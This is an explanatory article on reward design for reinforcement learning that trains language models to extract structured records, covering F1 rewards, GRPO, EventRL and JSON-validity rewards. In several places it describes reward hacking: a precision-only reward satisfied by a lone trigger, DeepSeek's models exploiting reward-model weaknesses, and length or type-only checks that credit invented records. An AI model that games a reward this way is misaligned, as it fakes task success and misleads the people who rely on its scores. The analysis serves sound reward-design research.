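# Reward design in reinforcement learning for language-model information extraction

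## What extraction asks of a language model, and how a reward can train it

Information extraction is the task of turning free text into structured records that a computer can store, search and count. Companies use it to read invoices, insurance claims and financial filings, and researchers use it to collect synthesis recipes from chemistry papers or drug side effects from case reports. Older systems filled fixed templates, and a new kind of document usually needed a new system. A large language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, can work from a written instruction instead. Its records often contain errors, and since 2024 several research groups have tried to remove them with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model produces an output, a reward function gives it a numerical score, and an update to the model makes high-scoring outputs more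 likely.

The instruction contains a schema, which lists and defines the permitted categories and fields. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 370 business documents, gives each field a name, a type and a plain-language description, and requires a null wherever the document has no answer. Much of the research on rewards concerns events. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines an event's trigger as the words that most clearly signal the event, and its arguments as the participants and circumstances, each with a role such as attacker or place. An event type is thus one kind of category, with the trigger and roles as its fields.

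Take this sentence:

> Police arrested two men in Leeds after a gang attacked a shop with hammers.

Suppose the schema has two categories:

- **Arrest**: an authority takes a person into custody. Fields: trigger, agent, person, place, charge.
- **Attack**: someone uses violence against a person or property. Fields: trigger, attacker, target, instrument.

The gold annotation, the reference answer for scoring, is then:

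```
Arrest(trigger="arrested", agent="Police", person="two men",
       place="Leeds", charge=null)
Attack(trigger="attacked", attacker="a gang", target="a shop",
       instrument="hammers")
```

The charge stays empty because the sentence mentions none.

### Five faults in one output

A model might return this instead:

```
Arrest(trigger="arrested", agent="Police", person="two men",
       place="Leeds", charge="armed robbery")
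Attack(trigger="attacked", attacker="a gang",
       target=["a shop", "shop"], place="Leeds")
Robbery(trigger="attacked", target="a shop")
```

| Fault | Where it occurs | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined category: the schema does not contain it | The Robbery record | The schema |
| Structural mismatch: a field attached to a category that does not permit it | The place under Attack | The schema |
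| Ungrounded value: the source text does not support it | The charge "armed robbery" | The source text |
| Over-generation: more items than the gold annotation contains | The duplicate target "shop", and 12 items in all against 8 | The gold annotation |
| Omission: the text states an item, the schema asks for it, and the output lacks it | The missing instrument, "hammers" | The gold annotation |

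Current models make such mistakes. Rathore, Ray and Kumar (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)*, ran six models on 1,530 sentences about making zeolites, a family of industrial catalysts, using a schema with 16 event types. For a sentence in which samples "were dispersed" in a solution, the output contained a "Disperse" event, although the schema has no such type and the action belongs under "Add". The output also labeled the word "then" in that sentence as a duration.

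Undefined categories and structural mismatches are failures to follow the instruction, and a program can find both without reading the source sentence. An ungrounded value is a hallucination, meaning that the model made it up. An error can be of both kinds. The invented charge also breaks the instruction if the schema says to leave unstated fields empty, and "Robbery" is both an invention and a failure to follow the instruction. *EventRL* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to train event extraction by reward, treats undefined types and mismatched structures as symptoms of both problems. Omission is a failure to follow the instruction. Over-generation can be either, since the repeated "shop" is grounded but unwanted, while a surplus item with no basis in the text is also a hallucination.

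Other papers define hallucination differently. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) includes departures from the user's instruction, and *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also counts omissions when the task requires a complete account of the input. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) limits the term to errors in the model's picture of the world and excludes cases where training has rewarded confident-sounding answers. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), the field has no consensus definition, and the share of papers that define the term has fallen steadily since 2021. For reward design, the last column of the table matters more than the label, because a reward function needs something to compare the output with.

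Even a simple comparison with the source can miss errors and reject correct extractions. *EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts a hallucination whenever an extracted trigger or argument does not appear word for word in the source. This check catches "armed robbery", but it would accept "then" as a duration because the word is in the sentence, and it would reject the date "2011-02-20" correctly taken from "20 Feb 2011".

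### Counting the mistakes

The standard score counts items. Let TP be the number of correct items, P the number the model returned and G the number in the gold annotation. Precision is TP/P, the share of returned items that are right. Recall is TP/G, the share of gold items that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to:

F1 = 2TP / (P + G)

Each filled field counts as one item. The gold annotation has 8 items. The faulty output has 5 under Arrest, 5 under Attack and 2 under Robbery, so the number of predicted items, P, is 12. Of these, 7 are correct. Precision is 7/12, or 0.58, recall is 7/8, or 0.88, and F1 is 14/20, or 0.70.

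The F1 score doesn't show which kind of error occurred. Deleting the invented charge would raise it to 14/19, or 0.74, and so would deleting the harmless duplicate "shop". F1 even penalizes an omission slightly more than an invention. Omitting "hammers" from a perfect record gives 14/15, or 0.933, while adding a false charge to it gives 16/17, or 0.941. A user who prefers a blank to a fabrication needs a different reward, or an addition to this one.

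Scores also depend on what counts as a match. Rathore and colleagues reduce words to their dictionary forms, then count each value as correct up to the number of times it occurs in the gold annotation. They score event types, triggers, roles and argument texts separately, so a correct phrase under the wrong role still earns credit for its text. Zhang and colleagues require an exact match after normalizing dates and spaces, and they give credit for a correct null, which the simple count above ignores.

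On the zeolite sentences, F1 was about 79 to 89 percent for event types but only about 55 to 67 percent for argument texts, and more elaborate prompts did little to improve the argument texts. Long documents also lead to omissions. In *ExtractBench*, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9 percent on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9 percent on those of more than fifty, where models often cut long lists short.

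### From copying gold answers to raising a score

The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects texts with their gold records and trains the model to reproduce each record token by token. The loss at each position, which training reduces, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token.

Gao and colleagues object that this loss is a poor measure of a record's quality. A wrong event type may differ from the right one by a single word. Suppose a gold record has 40 tokens and the model's probability for "Attack" falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The loss rises by about 1.1 at that position but by less than 0.03 when averaged over the record. If the model then writes "Robbery" and gets everything else right, all four items of the event count as wrong and F1 drops from 1.0 to 0.5. SFT does penalise the error, and more examples may correct it, but the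 size of the penalty bears little relation to the drop in F1.

There is a second mismatch. In SFT the model predicts each token after a correct beginning, whereas in use it must continue from its own earlier tokens, mistakes included. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, list this among the reasons to train on whole outputs. One cannot simply put F1 in place of the token loss, because parsing a record and counting matches gives no smooth slope for training to follow. Reinforcement learning gets round the difficulty by trial:

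1. **Sample.** The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. **Score.** The reward function gives each output a number.
3. **Compute advantages.** The advantage measures how much better an output scored than a baseline.
4. **Update.** Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of outputs with a negative one. Then the cycle starts again.

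Methods differ mainly in the baseline. Some train a second network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it and compares each output with the others from the same prompt, which saves memory, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used groups of 16. For a group of n outputs with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of output i is:

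Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the model produces four outputs for the sentence about Leeds, and each output's reward is its F1, or zero if a program cannot parse it. The four rewards have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.364.

| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
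| The correct record | 1.00 | +0.45 | +1.24 |
| The record with all five faults | 0.70 | +0.15 | +0.41 |
| Only the arrest, with "London" as the place | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| A sentence of prose and no record | 0.00 | −0.55 | −1.51 |

The update then works with the ratio ρᵢ between the output's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the model that sampled it. Training maximises the group average of

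min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

where "clip" holds the ratio within a narrow band around 1, so that one batch has little incentive to move the model far. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

The record with all five faults has a positive advantage because it scored above its group's average. GRPO applies one advantage to every token of an output, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, so this step makes the invented charge, "armed robbery", more likely along with the seven correct items. If the other three outputs had been perfect, the same record would have received an advantage of −1.73. A single update does not separate the parts of a record that raised the reward from those that lowered it, but over many samples the invented charge should tend to lower the score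 and so become less likely.

If all four outputs score 0.70, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. The same happens if all four are perfect or all four are unreadable. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations either add a tiny constant to the denominator or set the advantages to zero. A short proof in *ExTra* (2026) confirms that only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the model. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this condition in 28 to 45 percent of training batches for models trained on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

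A graded reward such as F1 produces fewer exact ties, but dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the difference between scores. If three outputs score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the best one receives an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. A trivial quirk of the scoring rule can therefore influence training as strongly as a real improvement.

### Rules and judges

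A rule-based reward comes from a program that checks the output against fixed criteria, such as whether it parses or matches the reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1* sums an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight for mathematics, code and logic. A judged reward comes from a model, either one trained to predict human preferences or a general language model given a marking guide. DeepSeek used trained reward models for helpfulness and safety, but not for reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit the reward models' weaknesses during large-scale training.

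Extraction seems well suited to rule-based rewards, since gold annotations already exist and F1 takes very little compute. Gao and colleagues saw less need for a judging model because the standard evaluation scores already reflect output quality clearly. But a rule inherits every flaw in the gold annotation. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a practitioner's worked example on military press releases from Afghanistan, describes a data set in which 197 of 4,822 items spell the province of Paktia as "paktya". An exact-match reward would mark the usual spelling wrong in those cases. The author's remedy is a table of aliases.

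A judge can accept a harmless variant without such a table, and it can assess fields that have no single correct wording. But it can also accept a fluently written mistake, and each judgement requires another model run. A judge may also rank several attempts instead of grading each one, though the top-ranked attempt may still be poor. Developers often combine the methods. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* begins with a gate, a check that an output must pass before it can earn any other reward. A reply that is not a structured object scores zero, so a judge doesn't need to read it.

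Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. For example, if the reward for the sentence about Leeds were precision alone, a model could get the maximum reward by returning only the trigger "arrested".

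## 2024: The evaluation score becomes the reward

In February 2024 Gao and colleagues published EventRL, which uses the F1 score as the reward for training a language model to extract events. They describe it as the first work to train large language models for this task on the quality of the finished extraction. Smaller, specialised networks had been trained this way before, including one that fills tables of financial events in *Revisiting the Evaluation of End-to-end Event Extraction* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2021). That paper gives the example of a share-freeze record with the right shareholder and number of shares but an outdated release date. The usual score gives credit for two fields out of three, although the record is unsafe to act on. The paper's stricter scores count the whole event as an error if any field contains a false value, and using those scores as rewards raised them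 by about 10%.

EventRL keeps the usual field-by-field score. Its quarrel is with the training loss.

### One wrong word

EventRL starts from the mismatch between token-level loss and F1. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with an example in which John Smith wins an election for mayor and an unknown assailant attacks a crowd with pepper spray. The gold annotation has an Elect event with two arguments (person and position) and an Attack event with three (attacker, target and instrument). Suppose the model gets everything right except that it labels the first event "Vote", which is not in the schema. It then also loses credit for the arguments "John Smith" and "Mayor", and F1 falls from 1 to 0.5 for triggers and to 0.6 for arguments.

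The formula for the slope of the SFT loss shows how little the loss distinguishes between tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, training pushes up that token's raw score with a strength of 1 − p. "Elect" with a probability of 0.3 gets a push of 0.7, and so does a closing bracket with the same probability, so SFT corrects "Vote" no more strongly than it corrects a missing bracket. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same formula to make a similar case about reasoning tasks.

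This weakness does not by itself require reinforcement learning. *Text2Event* (2021) trains an earlier event extractor first on fragments, such as an event type with its trigger, and only then on whole records, because the many brackets in full records carry little meaning and might mislead training. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) sorts tokens into groups and balances the loss between them. A similar weighting could make "Elect" count for more than a bracket. Gao and colleagues compare EventRL only with plain SFT and with prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4, so a reweighted loss might have done as well. However, reweighting would not give the model practice in continuing after it has generated "Vote" itself.

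### A sample against the usual answer

EventRL begins with ordinary SFT. The prompt defines each event type as a Python class, with a written definition and a list of fields, and the model replies with a list of filled-in records. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model answers each prompt twice. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token and so produces the model's usual answer, whose reward serves as the baseline. Nucleus sampling picks at random among the likeliest tokens, here those that together hold 95% of the probability. If Y is the sampled answer, Ŷ the greedy one, Y* the gold annotation and R the reward, the advantage of the sampled answer is:

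A = R(Y, Y*) − R(Ŷ, Y*)

The comparison with the greedy answer comes from *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016), which trained a model directly on the scores that researchers use to evaluate captions. The baseline requires one more run of the model, but no second network to predict rewards. Training raises a caption's probability only if it scores higher than the caption the model would give in actual use. On a standard captioning test, the method raised the best published score from 104.9 to 114.7.

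One sample per prompt gives little basis for comparison. Gao and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so many samples probably scored the same as the greedy answer. When the scores match, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example, just as in a GRPO group whose outputs all receive the same reward.

### Two stabilisers, one of them odd

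Gao and colleagues add two devices to keep training stable. The first is a teacher-forcing threshold. If the greedy answer scores below it, the model trains on the gold record instead of its own sample. They set the threshold at 70 for models with 7 billion parameters (7B) and at 30 for those with 13 billion (13B), so scores evidently run from 0 to 100.

The second is a lower bound on the advantage:

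A_clip = max(A, A_min)

Advantage clipping is meant to stop the model from forgetting examples whose advantages are too small to have much effect. Gao and colleagues give the setting as "advantage clipping at 10". On a 100-point scale, the natural reading is a minimum of +10, which, strangely, would give even poor samples a positive advantage. The table shows this reading and the other possible one, a minimum of −10, assuming that the greedy answer scored 75.

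| Score of the sample | Advantage | With a minimum of +10 | With a minimum of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| 75 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| 70 | −5 | +10 | −5 |
| 20 | −55 | +10 | −10 |

With a minimum of +10, every sample receives a positive reward. A record that scores 20 gets the same reward as one that equals the greedy answer, whereas the method of Rennie and colleagues would make it less likely. A minimum of −10 would still discourage bad samples, though less strongly. But samples that tie with the greedy answer would get a reward of zero, which does not fit the stated aim of giving every sample some influence.

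The positive reading, a minimum of +10, is less destructive than it looks. Rennie and colleagues briefly prove that adding the same constant to every advantage leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities must sum to one and cannot all rise together. Raising every advantage below 10 to 10 is the same as giving every sample a constant 10, plus any amount by which its advantage exceeds 10. On average, then, only samples that beat the greedy answer by more than 10 points would influence training, and the others would lose probability to them. Training would no longer distinguish a slightly worse record from a disastrous one.

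That proof assumes that samples follow the model's own probabilities. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 favours answers that are already likely, so a constant push tends to make them even more likely, whether they are good or bad. The average also emerges only over many samples, and EventRL trained for ten passes over 285 examples.

Gao and colleagues tested both devices by removing them in turn from LLaMa-7B, a version of Meta's Llama 2. The table gives F1 in percent. Event types are "held-in" if they also occur in the training data and "held-out" if they do not.

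| Training | Held-in triggers | Held-in arguments | Held-out triggers | Held-out arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.33 | 40.74 | 48.51 | 26.18 |
| EventRL, argument reward | 73.06 | 42.34 | 51.15 | 29.32 |
| … without teacher forcing | 65.38 | 27.25 | 47.34 | 19.28 |
| … without the lower bound | 67.60 | 39.68 | 46.37 | 24.21 |
| EventRL, product reward | 72.03 | 49.41 | 51.71 | 29.97 |
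| … without teacher forcing | 67.81 | 36.01 | 46.24 | 16.12 |
| … without the lower bound | 72.20 | 44.60 | 49.11 | 21.24 |

Without teacher forcing, reinforcement learning made the model worse than it was after SFT on all four measures, under both rewards. With the product reward, F1 for held-out arguments fell by ten points. Removing the lower bound did less damage, but the score for held-out arguments still fell below its SFT level. So in this set-up, the evaluation score did not improve the model without gold answers. EventRL combines reinforcement learning with further supervised training on the examples the model gets wrong. Gao and colleagues report no run with the supervised part alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reward.

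### Three ways to combine two scores

EventRL computes one F1 for triggers and another for arguments. Gao and colleagues tried three rewards:

- Argument-F1: the F1 for arguments alone
- Average-F1: the mean of the two scores
- Product-F1: the two scores multiplied together

Suppose a model finds most events but few of their participants, with a trigger F1 of 0.8 and an argument F1 of 0.2. The first row below shows its reward under each formula, and the next two show how much that reward would rise if either score improved by 0.1.

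| Trigger F1 | Argument F1 | Argument-F1 reward | Average-F1 reward | Product-F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The average rises by the same amount whichever score improves, so a lopsided model and a balanced one can receive the same reward. The product rises four times as much for a gain in the argument score as for an equal gain in the trigger score, because each score is weighted by the current value of the other. It therefore directs training towards the weaker task. The argument reward does not include the trigger score, but it still depends on the event type because an argument under the wrong type receives no reward.

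When an event has no arguments, a perfect answer has none to count, so argument F1 is zero divided by zero and the program has to assign it a value. If that value is zero, the perfect answer scores zero under the argument and product rewards and only half the maximum under the average. The sample prompt that Gao and colleagues print contains such a case, an Elect event with the trigger "election" and every other field empty.

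None of the three rewards uses the schema or the source text, so they penalize "Vote", which is not in the schema, as much as a wrong label that is.

### Small tests and uneven gains

The experiments use ACE05, a widely used collection of English texts annotated with 33 event types. Gao and colleagues chose seven of the most frequent types for training and 19 others for the held-out test. To keep the types balanced, they drew 50 training examples and 20 test examples for each. Some sentences are used for several types, which leaves 285 training examples, 125 for the held-in test and 380 for the held-out test. The prompt defines the new types, so the held-out test measures whether the model can apply definitions it was not trained on.

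The next table gives the mean of trigger F1 and argument F1, with the held-in score before the slash and the held-out score after it. CodeLLaMa is Llama 2 with additional training on code.

| Model | SFT | Argument-F1 | Average-F1 | Product-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-7B | 56.03 / 37.35 | 57.70 / 40.23 | 57.32 / 42.20 | 60.72 / 40.84 |
| LLaMa-13B | 63.69 / 42.04 | 64.77 / 42.95 | 65.90 / 43.23 | 63.94 / 44.41 |
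| CodeLLaMa-7B | 59.23 / 49.74 | 63.09 / 49.78 | 62.10 / 50.32 | 62.49 / 50.01 |
| CodeLLaMa-13B | 62.46 / 51.69 | 65.69 / 51.97 | 62.58 / 51.62 | 63.91 / 52.35 |

EventRL beats SFT in every comparison but one, but on new event types its advantage shrinks as the starting model improves. The best reward adds 4.9 points for LLaMa-7B and 2.4 for LLaMa-13B, but less than 0.7 for either CodeLLaMa model. With SFT alone, switching from LLaMa-7B to CodeLLaMa-7B adds 12.4 points, more than twice the gain from any reward in the table. The output format is Python code, so CodeLLaMa's training on code may have prepared it better for the task. On the trained event types, the gains for the CodeLLaMa models are larger, at 3.9 points for the 7B model and 3.2 for the 13B. Once a model could already handle the format, the rewards seem to have helped more on trained types than on new ones.

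An average can also rise while one of the scores in it falls. For CodeLLaMa-7B, the product reward raised the held-out mean by 0.27 points, from 49.74 to 50.01. Argument scores rose by 2.4 points, but trigger scores fell by 1.9.

Differences this small mean little on 380 sentences. If each sentence contains about one event, one more correct trigger raises trigger F1 by roughly a quarter of a point, while the score could vary by about 2.5 points either way depending on which sentences were chosen. Both methods were tested on the same sentences, so the difference between them is somewhat more reliable than either score, but Gao and colleagues report only one result for each setting. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single gain. It is unclear which reward is best. Average-F1 and Product-F1 each score highest in two of the four held-out comparisons, and Argument-F1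 scores highest in two of the four held-in ones.

Gao and colleagues sometimes claim more for the product reward than their table supports. They call it the best for LLaMa-7B on both tests, though Average-F1 did better on held-out types. They also credit it with a score of 65.90 for LLaMa-13B on the held-in test, but that score came from Average-F1, and the product reward reached 63.94. Moving from 7B to 13B with the product reward therefore added 3.2 points, not the 5.2 they imply. Larger models did not always do better. CodeLLaMa-34B, which they trained only with SFT, scored 48.75 on held-out types, a point below the 7B version, and they suspect overfitting.

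EventRL also reduced both kinds of schema error in LLaMa-7B:

| Training | Undefined event types | Structural mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 133 | 51 |
| Argument-F1 | 99 | 50 |
| Average-F1 | 87 | 35 |
| Product-F1 | 78 | 43 |

The fall from 133 to 78 undefined types is substantial, given that no reward checks for them specifically. They fell because they count against F1 like any other wrong item. But the chart does not show which test set was used or how many events each model returned, so a model could have made fewer of these errors only because it returned fewer events.

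A program can prevent both errors without any reward. *Text2Event* restricts the model at each step to continuations that the schema allows. After "Transfer", for example, the model can only choose "Ownership" or "Money". With 1% of the training data, this restriction raised trigger F1 from 13.2 to 17.9, but with all the data it raised F1 only from 68.6 to 69.6. The restriction blocks labels outside the schema, such as "Vote", but the model may still choose a wrong label within the schema instead of "Elect".

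Some individual outputs improved in ways that the schema could not have enforced. Given a sentence about British police arresting six people, the SFT model left the agent empty, while the model trained with the product reward filled in "police". In another sentence, a doctor named Troy Brennan comments on lawsuits. The SFT model labeled him a defendant, while the EventRL model left that field blank. Gao and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases cannot show how often such corrections happen.

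### What counts as a correct trigger

The definition of a correct item matters more once it determines the reward. In *EventRL*, Gao and colleagues define a trigger as correct if its event type matches the gold annotation, and an argument as correct if its event type and role match. This definition does not require the extracted words to match. If the code followed it exactly, a model could give "the" as the trigger of every attack and as every attacker, and still receive the full reward. *TextEE* (2023), an effort to standardise the evaluation of event extraction, also requires the start and end positions to match.

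One of Gao and colleagues' results rules out the literal reading for triggers, that a correct event type is enough. With one of the prompts they tried, GPT-4 scored 0.00 for triggers and 5.66 for arguments on the held-out types. A correct argument needs a correct event type, so if triggers needed only that, some of them would have counted as correct too. The program must therefore have checked something else, most likely the trigger's wording. In another example, a sentence about a bankruptcy discharge, the SFT model gave "discharge" as the trigger and the EventRL model gave "bankruptcy", both under the right event type. Gao and colleagues treat "bankruptcy" as a correction, but a reward based on type alone could not have taught it.

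It is less clear whether the program also compared the wording of arguments. Gao and colleagues say they follow *Text2Event*, which locates each argument in the sentence. Because a generated record contains words but no positions, *Text2Event* infers an argument's position by taking the matching phrase nearest to the trigger.

Such details make it risky to compare scores across papers. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, found that three common ways of preparing ACE05 produce 5,055 to 5,349 triggers and 6,040 to 9,683 arguments. Changing only the preparation moved *Text2Event*'s trigger score by 2.5 to 4.7 points, about as much as EventRL's largest held-out gain. EventRL's comparisons with SFT avoid this problem because both sides use the same data.

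### Preference pairs instead of a score

Two other projects from 2024 also tried to go beyond SFT, and neither used F1 as the reward. In May, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *ADELIE*, trained a 7B Llama 2 model on 83,585 extraction examples and 320,000 general ones, then continued with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It needs no sampling during training and no separate reward function. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is:

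−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the fixed SFT model, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

People usually choose the preferred answers, but extraction data already contain correct ones, so Qi and colleagues built the preference pairs automatically. They sampled five answers to each prompt and scored them with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared sequences of one to four words. They could not use F1 because some of their tasks ask for answers in ordinary sentences. If the best and worst of the five scores differed by more than 10%, those two answers became a pair. This gave 2,996 pairs, and another 6,989 paired the gold answer with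 the model's worst answer.

BLEU brings back the problem that EventRL set out to solve. If a 40-word record is perfect except for "Vote" in place of "Elect", the error spoils at most one single word, two two-word sequences, three three-word sequences and four four-word sequences, and BLEU falls from 1 to about 0.93. This record and a perfect one would not form a pair, because the gap is under 10%. In a record of fewer than about 27 words, the same error could make the gap large enough. Comparing the gold answer with the worst attempt may still catch the error if no other attempt scored worse.

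Qi and colleagues found that DPO brought a "generally modest" improvement on data sets kept out of training. On tasks with a fixed schema, average F1 rose from 34.5 to 35.5 when the prompt contained no examples, and from 42.6 to 42.7 when it contained some. Without examples, scores rose by 2.4 points for event triggers and 2.1 for event arguments, but fell by 0.6 for named entity recognition. Adding more automatic pairs did not help, but Qi and colleagues suggest that human-labelled pairs might.

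*PVminerLLM2* (2026), which extracts information from what patients write, later applied the argument about token-level loss to preference training. Most tokens in a structured record are formatting and do not affect its correctness, so weighting all tokens equally weakens the training signal. The paper's version of DPO gives formatting tokens zero weight and concentrates on the category labels and extracted phrases.

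The other project, *ChatUIE* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, March 2024), trained a model to supply the reward by scoring correct extractions above incorrect ones. It created many of the incorrect extractions by replacing the right event type with one that is easy to confuse with it, as "Vote" might be with "Elect". It then used Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method from which GRPO takes its clipped update, to raise the reward, and restricted decoding to words from the input and the required format. On a Chinese financial data set, reinforcement learning raised trigger F1 from 81.40 to 83.20 and argument F1 from 70.48 to 73.01. These figures are averages over five runs, so they are more dependable than single results.

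Argument F1 rose because recall increased from 63.93 to 72.39, even though precision fell from 78.53 to 73.63. The model found more of the arguments in the gold annotation, but a larger share of the arguments it returned were wrong.

ADELIE and EventRL used different data and tests, so their published scores do not show which approach works better. When Adjali and colleagues re-implemented both in 2026, ADELIE scored about two points higher on average.

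## 2025: Rewarding valid structure and obedience to the instruction

EventRL needed a gold record for every training text, and gold records take a lot of work to produce. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had people write reference answers for 35 documents in *ExtractBench*, which predates Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. The work took 67.9 hours, including about eight hours for each company filing with a 369-field schema. A program can check some properties of an output without a gold record, such as whether it parses, has the required fields and keeps to a stated word limit. In 2025 several groups built rewards largely from such checks.

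Most of them worked with JSON, a text format that stores data as nested pairs of keys and values. A JSON schema lists the keys an output must have and the type of value each key takes, and free software can test any output against it. One missing bracket or stray comma makes a whole JSON record unreadable.

### Matching keys and matching length

Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, wanted a small model that could convert drug manufacturers' old paper-style production records into JSON. To avoid having to annotate existing documents, they had a language model generate filled-in JSON records first, then write a document based on each one, padded with definitions and unrelated remarks. Each record could serve as the gold annotation for its document.

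The reward compares the output with that record. Let K and K* be the sets of keys in the output and the gold record, M the number of shared keys with identical values, and L and L* the two lengths:

R = ½ [ M / |K ∪ K*| + min(L, L*) / max(L, L*) ]

An output that does not parse earns zero. A second reward is 1 if the reply has both a reasoning block and an answer block, and 0 otherwise.

The length term is meant to encourage complete records, but it doesn't depend on what they contain. The table applies the formula to the five-field Arrest record from the sentence about Leeds.

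| Output | Matching term | Length term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five fields correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Five fields of the right total length, every value wrong | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Only the trigger and the agent, both correct | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A model therefore gets a higher reward for inventing the entire record than for giving two correct values and leaving out the rest. The algorithm also rounds the reward to one decimal place. If the length is right, one wrong value among n fields lowers the reward by 1/(2n), so in a record with more than ten fields, an output with a single error still gets the full reward after rounding.

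Agarwal and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 20,000 examples with this reward, then fine-tuned it on another 10,000 with SFT. On a test of about 6,500 documents, it got 62.41% of fields right on average, against 42.88% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.43% for the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Only 0.27% of its output was extraneous or malformed, compared with about 11% for the other two. But the other two were general models without this training. Agarwal and colleagues also give no score from before the SFT stage, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to copy gold records in that stage.

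### Partial credit for nearly valid output

For *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 40,706 real schemas from the web, with an average nesting depth of almost 17 levels. Automatic generators and prompted models both failed to produce valid matching records at scale, which ruled out ordinary SFT on these schemas. Reinforcement learning doesn't require such records, because a validator can score the model's own attempts using only the schema, and the model can learn from those scores.

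A reward of 1 for a valid record and 0 for anything else teaches the model little when successes are rare. One task asks the model to copy a string full of backslashes and quotation marks into a record without breaking it. Before training, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B succeeded 8.37% of the time. If every attempt had that chance, a group of eight attempts would contain no success about half the time, and the model learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal.

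Lu and colleagues therefore grade each attempt:

R = correct tokens / all tokens

If the record contains an error, the validator cuts it there, patches the gap and checks the remainder. A learned reward model supplies a second score. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt. The language model also writes short comments about the structure before each field, and the validator ignores these comments. The next table gives the percentage of valid outputs across three tasks, two of which also test whether the model follows special instructions inside the schema.

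| Model | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.51 | 56.48 | 72.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.45 | 60.59 | 79.67 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.06% on the same tasks. The improvement came more from letting the model plan the structure in comments than from the graded validator's partial credit. In a shorter experiment with the 3B model, a pass-or-fail reward raised the score from 28.51% to 31.15%. Replacing that reward with the graded validator brought the score to 35.59%, while keeping it and adding the comments brought the score to 44.89%, a gain about three times as large.

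The benefit also carried over unevenly to a test closer to extraction, in which models fill in the arguments of software functions from a user's request. The 8B model scored 70.10% after reinforcement learning and 52.69% after SFT, but the 3B model scored lower after reinforcement learning (57.00%) than after SFT (64.10%).

Graded rewards of this kind remain in use. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives 1 for a valid and complete record, 0.5 for valid JSON with missing or mistyped fields, and 0 for anything else. *SVGFaith* (2026) ranks outputs in seven tiers, from cut-off text to a strictly valid result.

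None of these checks compares the output with the source text. Lu and colleagues' basic task has no source text, and the model may invent any content that fits the schema. Applied to the sentence about Leeds, their validator would give full marks to an output that reported an arrest in London.

### Syntax weighted above content

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, kept a term for content but gave it less weight than structure. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write recipes as JSON objects. Their reward adds five terms:

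R = 1.0 R_valid + 1.0 R_struct + 0.5 R_format + 0.5 R_correct + 0.1 R_length

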